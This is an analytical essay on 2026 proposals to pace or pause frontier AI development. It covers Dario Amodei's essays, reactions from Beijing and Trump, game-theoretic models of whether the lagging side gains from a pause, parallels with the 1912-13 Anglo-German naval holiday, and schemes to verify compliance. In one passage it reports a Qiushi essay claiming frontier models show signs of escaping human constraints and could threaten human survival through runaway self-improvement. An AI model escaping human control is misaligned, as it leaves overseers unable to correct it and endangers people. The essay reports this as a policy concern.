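For the third step, Amodei described several levels of possible agreement, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. The next would require testing before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". A full pause would go further than any of these, because even under the speed limit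 both countries would keep building better models.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to compute and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wanted the United States to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also claimed that coordinated pacing would let developers do the necessary safety work without sacrificing America's lead. After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called in a post on X for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China".

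| Proposal | What it would stop or slow | For how long | Who would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Until developers can build it safely | A coalition led by the United States and China |
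| AI Futures Project, first option | Improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | Temporarily | American companies at first |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for the tools to slow automated AI research | Not specified | An international effort with US support |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of improvement, while training continues | No fixed period; even a year or two gained would help | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then China if possible |

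### Who backed the essay, and who objected

Other industry leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Altman also welcomed the idea of federal safety standards, and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also develops frontier models and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right".

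Endorsing restraint was easier than exercising it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Either company could have slowed down at any time, but it risked losing customers and investors to a rival that did not.

Some critics thought Amodei was looking after his own company. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, and favoured regulation. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow.

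Others thought the plan was too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 when, in Häggström's view, the driver has to stop.

These critics wanted incompatible changes. A stronger plan might have satisfied Häggström, but Palihapitiya would presumably have liked it even less, and Karpf's complaint would still have applied if Anthropic had helped to design it.

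### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry responded two days after the essay appeared, when a reporter asked about it at a regular press conference. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown in the reply.

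The state-run Global Times had been harsher the day before, describing the essay in an editorial as a veiled call to contain China and "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". The commerce ministry, in remarks the paper carried on Monday, called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Amodei held no government office, and Stan says the ministry treated his blog post like White House policy.

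The Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet wanted to slow China down by restricting chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The paper chose these experts to support its case, so they are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion, but Xiang's summary of both parts of Amodei's argument was broadly accurate.

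The essay had also come out at a bad time for US–China relations. Days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used the technique.

Amodei had asked for both cooperation and chip controls, so the Chinese replies don't show how Beijing would respond to an offer of restraint without the controls. Lizzi C. Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also cutting China off from frontier compute. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks Washington must be prepared to use "the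 threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

Chinese officials do talk about the dangers of AI. ABC News reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently written that China should set up a system for preventing and managing AI security risks faster, and that Xi Jinping had called for a global framework for governing AI. Neither remark, as reported, was about slowing development. A more alarming November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints and raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. A Qiushi essay carries more official weight than a Global Times editorial, but it does not commit the government to anything.

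Before September, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai had described an earlier Anthropic argument about self-improving AI as a public call for a global pause. They judged that both the public and the industry had received it less well than Anthropic expected.

### Trump's reply

President Trump also responded to the calls for a slowdown within days. On 13 September, he told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). By the next day, he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

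Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI leadership as central to the contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible to preserve that lead. He and his allies dismissed the AI companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. Congress was divided and had done little. Garekar expected no major safety legislation or global cooperation before a serious incident.

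Trump's answer had more practical effect than Beijing's. The second and third steps of Amodei's plan relied on the American government, so without the president's support China had no offer to accept.

### The Washington summit and the meeting in Shenzhen

On 20 September, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That month, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two governments to go further and start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect a treaty, but thought that recent incidents and signs of interest made such talks worth trying.

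Xi visited Washington a few days later for a three-day summit. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Neither the channel nor the dialogue would slow development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

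Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, in remarks that *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reproduces. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of the technology. A week later, officials had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

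On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told him that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the summit that day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

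The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not the military agreement. Neither report describes a separate session of the AI dialogue planned for November.

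Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments had not got far on Amodei's scale. The military agreement resembles his easiest level, a ban on certain dangerous uses, although Bessent described no way to check compliance. Exchanging advice on testing falls short of the second level, because neither country would have to test a model or withhold one that failed. Neither government had announced talks on a speed limit. Neither has used Amodei's scale to describe the talks, so this comparison is an inference.

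### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from AI, and he believed developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief. He still wanted to slow down during what he called the most treacherous stretch of the journey.

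He now summarised his third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which combined the two demands that Chinese commentators had called contradictory. He praised the White House for setting up the incident channel, but most of his new proposals were for American legislation. He wanted the law to make companies assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. He also wanted it to set speed limits so that AI development never became fully self-improving, and to control the pace of frontier development more generally.

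As a first step towards a speed limit, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this so inadequate that he revised his comparison with a driver in fog, who now slowed from 90 km/h to 85 instead of to 50.

Amodei sounded more open to a pause in remarks reported on 7 December. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but questioned whether such an agreement could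 last. He preferred broader measures, including national regulation, limits on distillation and, again, chip export controls.

The December remarks fit "infeasible" better than "undesirable". He still doubted that a pause would hold, but a freeze that bound China would address his worry about authoritarian states developing advanced AI first, which may be why he was willing to consider it.

### The reception in 1912–13 and in 2026

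Chinese commentators responded to Amodei's essay much as German officials had to Churchill's speeches, though this comparison is an inference. Both groups suspected that the side ahead wanted to protect its lead, and both had some reason to. Churchill had threatened to build two ships for every one Germany added, and Amodei asked for chip controls in the same essay that proposed coordination. Guo's call for everyone to work together was as non-committal as Bethmann Hollweg's answer to the Reichstag in 1913. At home, opponents suspected Churchill of courting the radicals and Amodei of seeking commercial advantage. But Churchill ran the British building programme and his government let him repeat the offer, whereas Amodei ran one company and his president rejected a slowdown almost immediately. The Kaiser had wanted Churchill to drop the subject, while Xi has urged Trump to coordinate on AI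 safety. German admirals' only fear about battleships was having too few, whereas some Chinese officials say that AI could endanger the country that builds it.

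## Would a pause leave the side that is behind better or worse off?

The naval holiday would have left Germany as far behind Britain as it already was. To judge whether that was a good deal, German leaders had to compare that position with where Germany would stand if they refused and both countries kept building. China would have to make a similar comparison if the United States proposed a pause in frontier AI.

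### One year of building

Maurer counts 29 British and 17 German capital ships launched in the naval race from 1908 to 1912, but these totals fit a longer period, from the launch of the Dreadnought in February 1906 to the end of 1912. The British figure includes the battle cruisers Australia and New Zealand, which those Dominions paid for.

Britain therefore had 1.71 capital ships for each German one, and a lead of 12. Under the Manchester offer of October 1913, Germany would have put off building two ships and Britain four. The table adds one year's new ships to Maurer's totals and leaves out ships already under construction, which both navies would have finished anyway.

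| | British ships | German ships | British ships per German ship | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 29 | 17 | 1.71 | 12 |
| Germany builds two, Britain four | 33 | 19 | 1.74 | 14 |
| Germany builds two, Britain three | 32 | 19 | 1.68 | 13 |
| Germany builds two, Britain two | 31 | 19 | 1.63 | 12 |

If Britain built all four ships, refusing the holiday cost Germany nearly £6 million and left it slightly weaker relative to Britain. If Britain built only three, Germany's naval strength relative to Britain's improved a little.

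The general condition is easy to derive. Let B and G be the existing British and German fleets, and b and g the ships each country adds by racing. Racing improves Germany's ratio if

(B + b) / (G + g) < B / G

Multiplying out and cancelling the term that appears on both sides leaves

b / g < B / G

Racing therefore helps the side behind only if its fleet grows by a larger percentage than its rival's. On Maurer's totals, if Germany built two ships, Britain would have needed to build 3.4 to keep the ratio between the fleets the same. If the starting ratio was 16 to 10 instead, Britain would have needed 3.2. Either way, Germany would lose ground if Britain built four ships and gain if it built three. The March 1912 offer of five British ships for three German ones was much closer to break-even, at 1.67 British ships per German ship, compared with a starting ratio of 1.7 or 1.6.

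The British lead in numbers is a stricter test, because it shrinks only if Britain builds fewer ships than Germany. The ratio mattered more to a German admiral planning a defensive battle in the North Sea, and the lead to Britain when it decided how many ships it could spare for the Mediterranean.

The exemption for Canadian ships makes less difference to this comparison than German officials' complaints suggest. If Britain had built three extra ships with or without a holiday, the ratio would have risen to 1.88 with a holiday and 1.89 without one. Germany had good reason to resent the extra ships, but refusing the holiday would not have stopped them.

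### What Berlin had to believe

Germany's best choice depended on how many ships it expected Britain to build. If Germany was sure the number would be three or four, then on Maurer's totals, refusing the holiday would improve its expected ratio only if the chance of four was below about 41 per cent. Refusing therefore made sense for an official who expected the Cabinet to cut the programme, but not for one who trusted Churchill to get all four ships. The dispute over the 1914 estimates came close enough to a cut to make expecting one reasonable.

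Müller seems to have held both views. He forecast that Britain would build five ships a year, but still hoped that building three a year would eventually bring the German fleet to two-thirds of British strength. At those rates, the German fleet would reach only three-fifths of British strength in the long run. To reach two-thirds, Germany needed Britain to build no more than four and a half ships a year.

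According to Maurer, Tirpitz had concluded by the spring of 1914 that building more ships would only strengthen Churchill's ability to keep Britain ahead, though the Kaiser still wanted more. The condition above then favoured a holiday, but Tirpitz did not change his mind about one. A single year of building would have changed the ratio by less than two per cent, and he had more to lose from a breach in the Navy Law.

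### How far behind is China?

Analysts usually express the gap in AI as a time lag, because AI models can't be counted like battleships. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two countries, puts the lagging country six months behind. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is a judgment rather than a measurement. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected open-source models, foreign programmes and others to match Mythos, its model known for finding security flaws in software, within six to 18 months.

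In July, Anthropic said Chinese rivals were catching up rapidly through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The company was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so it had an interest in making the threat sound urgent.

The gap in compute is much wider. According to The Decoder, an analysis that Anthropic cited in May forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would supply only four per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and two per cent in 2027. These figures understate what Chinese developers can use, since they also have Nvidia chips. Anthropic estimated that with stricter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. In November the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about seven per cent of the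 capacity of the world's largest.

Anthropic says Chinese models are still close behind because their developers smuggle chips, rent American compute in foreign data centres and distil American models. If that is right, Washington has some influence over how fast China catches up. But China also has its own strengths. Ferguson notes that it generates more electricity than the United States and can build data centres faster.

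### Three designs for a pause

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, offers a rough way to convert months into capability. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

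Suppose that China is six months behind on this measure and improving as fast as the United States. Six months is 1.67 doublings, so the American time horizon is about 3.2 times the Chinese one, or 27 hours compared with 8.5. The table shows both countries' time horizons after a year without a deal and under three kinds of agreement. The figures are illustrative and hold only if the trend continues and neither country cheats.

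| | United States after a year | China after a year | American multiple | When China reaches 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 272 hours | 86 hours | 3.2 | After 6 months |
| Each side freezes where it stands | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 3.2 | Not during the freeze |
| Common ceiling of 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours | 1 | After 6 months |
| Equal limit at half the present speed | 86 hours | 27 hours | 3.2 | After 12 months |

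A freeze is the closest match to Churchill's holiday, and the same condition applies as for ships. China would lose by accepting only if its time horizon would otherwise grow by a larger percentage than America's. If Chinese horizons doubled every three months while American ones kept doubling every 3.6, a year of racing would cut the ratio of American to Chinese horizons from 3.2 to 2. If Chinese horizons took 4.5 months to double, the ratio would rise to 5. Chinese leaders should refuse a freeze if they believe the first forecast and consider one if they believe the second.

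In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months during a freeze on models, so the side behind could catch up faster if development resumed. The time it would need to reach the leader's frozen level falls from 12 months at the start of the freeze to 5.7 months after two years. A freeze that let both countries keep adding chips would therefore erode part of the leader's advantage.

Under a common ceiling, the leader stops and the side behind continues until it reaches the same level. Of the three designs, this one favors China most, but only if the agreement lasts long enough for China to catch up. A three-month pause would end with China still about three months behind. The parties could also set the ceiling above the best existing model. With a ceiling of 216 hours, three doublings above today's level, American developers would reach it after about 11 months and Chinese developers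 after about 17. Both countries would know in advance when the American lead was due to end.

An equal speed limit is harder to judge because the answer depends on how one measures the lag. If both countries halved their speed, the ratio of the American time horizon to the Chinese one would stay the same. China would need 12 months to reach today's American level, and a Chinese official could fairly say that the deal had doubled the delay. But the difference between the two time horizons would grow to only 59 hours after a year, compared with 186 hours without a deal.

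By contrast, a limit that only the faster country would reach would slow only that country. If a shortage of compute already held Chinese developers to one doubling every 4.5 months, a limit at that speed would stop the American lead from growing. Amodei's proposal to limit recursive self-improvement might work this way if American developers are further along in automating their research.

### How much the leader can slow down alone

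The leader can slow down a little without an agreement. Amodei argues that democracies acting alone can delay their progress only by the length of their lead, because a rival that kept going would then have caught up. With a six-month lead, American developers could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. Either would delay their progress by six months and use up the lead.

This assumes that China would keep the same speed while American developers slowed. Gan's model drops that assumption. The side behind advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing knowledge from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At the start, 81 per cent of its progress comes from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to absorb, so the side behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag.

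*America First*, a Substack essay that labels its argument speculation, reaches a similar conclusion. If Chinese releases depend heavily on the capabilities of public American models, American laboratories might agree among themselves to slow the frontier and still keep their lead. The essay proposes measuring how much each foreign release builds on American models. It also points out that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work much. Chinese officials would have reason to distrust such a slowdown, since it could hide a growing lead.

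Amodei's argument explains why he can ask for both pacing and chip controls in the same essay. A longer lead would give American developers more time for safety work before they needed China's agreement. The controls put China further behind, and the slowdown reduces the American lead only by the amount the controls added.

### What China could expect without a deal

The November chip rule worsened China's prospects without an agreement. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

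Doubling the interval would not necessarily halve Moonshot's progress, because each release might be a larger improvement. But if overall Chinese progress did halve, a year of racing would raise the American multiple in the example above from 3.2 to about 10. China would then gain more from a freeze, and the United States would forgo a larger lead.

Chinese leaders may not expect so large an effect. In December the Chinese developer DeepSeek said, according to TechNode, that Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a finished model is usually easier than training a new one, so this is only modest evidence that China can replace Nvidia. But Chinese leaders who expect their own chip industry to close the gap in a few years would see a long freeze as worse for China than a short one.

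A bleak outlook could also lead China to move against Taiwan instead of negotiating. Ferguson thinks Beijing has rational grounds for insecurity, because the United States is likely to be the first to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. He fears that China might respond by trying to control the Taiwan Strait and with it TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the most advanced chips. He suggests that China might not need to invade and could begin by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. He argues for a new détente based on AI arms control. On his account, chip controls might make a pause more attractive to China, but they would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely.

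### The case for accepting, and the case for refusing

The simplest reason for the side that is behind to welcome a pause is that it expects to lose the race. Goldstein and Salib write that the country that comes second could be annihilated in a war against an opponent whose AI gives it unassailable military dominance. A country that believes this and doubts that it can overtake its rival should prefer almost any agreement that stops the rival.

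A second reason is that an AI catastrophe would not be confined to the country that caused it. Battleships were different, because no British or German official thought that building one might destroy both countries. In his main scenario, Gan sets the chance of catastrophe without any pacing at 75 per cent, and he also tests 25 per cent. He argues that if both countries stop AI development but continue safety research, each reduces the danger without conceding progress to the other.

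Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this danger should outweigh the prize. In their model two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The best choice depends on four things:

- how far apart the two countries are;
- how much the winner gains over the loser;
- how certain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence;
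- how bad they think a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely.

The paper finds four kinds of outcome. If both countries fear a catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause, but each worries that the other will carry on. The leader does worst in the fourth outcome, where it pauses out of caution and the side behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

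The following is a simplified version of the calculation, not the paper's own formula. Suppose the leader has paused, racing would give the side behind a one-in-five chance of a victory it would otherwise miss, and victory is worth 1. The expected gain from racing is 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.17, and the expected loss is 0.15 times the harm from a catastrophe. Racing stops being worthwhile once that harm exceeds about 1.1, slightly more than victory is worth. If the chance of winning were one in two, the harm would have to exceed about 2.8. A country close behind therefore needs to fear AI more than a country far behind before it will accept a pause.

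The opposing argument is that a pause would make China's inferiority permanent. Salib and his co-author think Beijing will refuse any pacing deal that does this. Anthropic has given Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. According to Ferguson, its May paper said American policymakers should aim "to lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, describes the paper's two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead. In the other, China is about level, which Anthropic treats as authoritarian leadership in AI. The newsletter objects to how confidently Anthropic asserts such beliefs. Setting the same ceiling for both countries would produce the near-parity Anthropic warns against, so an American government that shared its view would offer either a freeze that preserved the American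 lead or no deal.

China may also believe that it is gaining ground. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times report, quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China because it is closing the gap. If the gap is closing, then by the condition for ships, China is better off racing than pausing.

The two arguments rest on different forecasts, so new evidence could change which one persuades Beijing. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes China's rejection of a slowdown as probably a product of present geopolitics. Singer thinks China's position may well change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A series of failed Chinese releases after the chip rule might also change it, because Beijing would then have more to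 gain from a freeze. It would have less to gain if Chinese models drew level.

### What the leader could add

Japan accepted three-fifths of American naval strength in 1922 partly because it got a freeze on bases in the western Pacific in return. The United States could likewise offer China something besides its own restraint. Four possible inducements come up in the debate or follow from it, and each has a serious drawback.

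Access to chips would probably be worth the most to China. Washington could suspend the November rule or license a fixed amount of compute for as long as the pause lasted. But the leader would be strengthening the country it worried about. In Gan's model, a country six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Offering access would also mean relaxing the export controls that Amodei wants to keep.

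Salib's threat of throttling is the opposite approach. A threat that works requires little of the side making it, and it makes refusal less attractive, as Churchill's two-for-one pledge was meant to do. But it also supports the Chinese view that pacing is a form of containment. Existing controls might work better as a bargaining chip if Washington said which ones it would lift in return for a verified pause, but no American official has publicly named any.

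Safety research is less contentious. Gan finds that if both countries commit to matching safety research and can verify it, each gains more from co-operating and less from a breakout. In his example, this extends the period for which an agreement is worth keeping from 18.9 months to 25.5. Sharing the research is different from matching it. If American developers handed over their safety methods, some of those methods would also help the recipients build better models, because a developer that can control a model more reliably can give it harder work. Washington might therefore be least willing to share the most useful findings.

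Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China share the benefits by jointly backing the world's best AI laboratory. Neither would then have to fear coming second. But if the laboratory were American, China would be supporting a company that a future president could order to stop sharing, perhaps after its models had become decisive. China would want safeguards such as its own copy of the models, but a copy would also let it leave the arrangement and continue alone.

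Finally, the leader could freeze its own models while letting the side behind improve up to a set limit. If China could improve by one doubling while the United States stood still, the American multiple would fall from 3.2 to 1.6 and China's lag from 6 months to 2.4. Beijing could present this as a gain, and Washington would still be ahead. Chile's near-equality with Argentina, obtained in 1902, is a precedent for letting the side behind improve its position.

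But a narrower gap makes a pause harder to keep. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when two countries are nearly level, because a small breach could decide who wins. Gan reaches a similar result for a different reason, which is that a country has less time to respond to a rival's secret progress when the two are equally capable. The terms most likely to persuade China to sign would therefore require the closest checks on both countries.

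## How could each side check that the other had stopped?

Churchill's first offer included a simple check. Britain would not begin its ships until it saw whether Germany had begun its own. This was mostly practical in 1912, because nobody could hide a half-built battleship for long. An AI pause would be harder to check, because a forbidden training run can look from outside like permitted work on the same chips.

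### What outsiders could see in 1912

Naval budgets and the Navy Law's timetable were public. British naval intelligence officers also followed Reichstag debates, newspaper notices of launches and German technical journals, as Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. Britain's naval attaché in Berlin toured the shipyards. Krupp, which made most of the German navy's heavy guns, often let foreign officers into its works at Essen. Until the end of 1909, Britain had no secret service and its navy had only £500 a year for secret work.

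A battleship took years to build, so an attaché could discover a new one several months after work began and still give useful warning. For a long time the Admiralty was also confident that British yards could outbuild any rival. If Germany began extra ships, Britain could start later and probably still finish first.

Work done away from the slipways was harder for outsiders to follow. A dreadnought's guns and turrets took longer to make than its hull, so a country that secretly stockpiled guns and turrets could begin a ship on the published date and finish it much sooner than its rivals expected. Attachés could report that Krupp was expanding, but they could not tell from the size of a workshop how much the German government meant to order.

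### The scare of 1909

In October 1908 the Berliner Tageblatt reported that the German navy had assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme to builders about six months early. Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed the story and reported that yards were collecting materials. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him visit.

The Admiralty then turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was now a senior manager at the arms company Vickers. The Schichau yard turned him away too, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a large battleship on a slip that a small cruiser had only recently left. In Hamburg he found no extra warship at the Blohm & Voss yard, but the plating shop seemed too busy for the orders it had. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second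 half of 1909. The main British arms companies together used about that much in a year.

The director of naval intelligence calculated that Germany could be starting each year's ships about fourteen months before Britain ordered its own for that year. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and now feared 17 or even 21, against 18 British ones. Grey questioned the German ambassador about it. Crowds and newspapers took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered eight dreadnoughts, after ordering two the year before.

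The reports of early orders were correct. At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that the navy had promised one ship to Schichau and another to Blohm & Voss the previous autumn. He said the navy wanted a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April. In August the Cologne Gazette admitted that a yard had laid down one of the 1909 dreadnoughts early, according to the United Press Association's *The German Navy*.

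But neither ship entered service early. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because the navy made hasty design changes and armour arrived late. By the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, fewer than the Admiralty had expected before the scare.

British intelligence had therefore been right about the orders but wrong about how quickly Germany could build. Visitors noticed the excellent machinery, but not the paperwork and late deliveries that slowed the work. Heath also took Schichau's refusals as a sign that the yard was hiding something. Seligmann thinks the Admiralty was probably prudent to assume the worst. Tirpitz had done something he had always denied doing, so British officials no longer believed his assurances about completion dates.

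Churchill's terms suggest that a naval holiday would not have solved this problem, because they covered the start of new ships but not the manufacture of their guns. Either navy could have spent the year stockpiling turrets and armour, then finished its postponed ships faster than usual.

### Talks on exchanging information

During the scare, Grey suggested in the Commons that each navy let the other's attaché see how far its capital ships had progressed. Germany did not agree. In August 1910 Britain proposed exchanging information as one of several possible naval agreements, and Germany was willing to discuss it. The two governments worked on the details in 1911. In March of that year, Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that an exchange would protect both countries from surprises. In the same speech he dismissed international control of armaments as impracticable and likely to cause constant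 distrust.

The exchange never began. The Agadir crisis, a confrontation over Morocco that summer, damaged relations before the governments had settled the terms. By February 1912 they were bargaining over the Novelle and British neutrality instead, and they never finished the smaller agreement.

Churchill revived the idea in the memorandum he wrote in May 1914 for his proposed visit to Kiel. Maurer describes this part of the memorandum as a plan for formal mutual inspections. Churchill thought these "would go a long way to stopping the espionage on both sides", which he considered a continuing cause of suspicion. His colleagues stopped the visit, so he never put the plan to Tirpitz, and war broke out about ten weeks later.

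### The checks proposed for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification of an AI agreement into two parts. Inspectors would first have to confirm that each country had described its declared computing accurately and that this computing followed the rules. They would then have to confirm that there was no undeclared computing, in known data centres or hidden ones.

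Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be enough on its own. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices that either sample the data passing between chips or measure something physical, such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. A violator would look for the weakest point, so a set of checks is roughly as reliable as its least reliable part.

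The table gives the author's summary judgments, which draw on the studies discussed below.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and supply records | Chips missing from declared sites | Untracked older chips; what any chip is doing | Who owns chips and where they are | Yes, if inspectors can enter the sites |
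| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites; what the chips are doing | Few | Yes, for large sites |
| Records made by the chips | The code and data a chip used | Work on older or compromised chips | Models and code, if the protection fails | For commercial secrets, but not against a major power |
| Network and power monitoring | Undeclared work in known data centres | Small jobs; hidden sites | Network data could expose models; power readings reveal much less | Not yet in a real agreement |
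| Inspection of training records | False accounts of how a developer trained a model | Runs in undeclared data centres | Code, data and models | Not between rival states |
| Embedded evaluators | Broken rules and unannounced projects inside a company | Projects elsewhere | Most of what the company knows | Yes, in a willing company |
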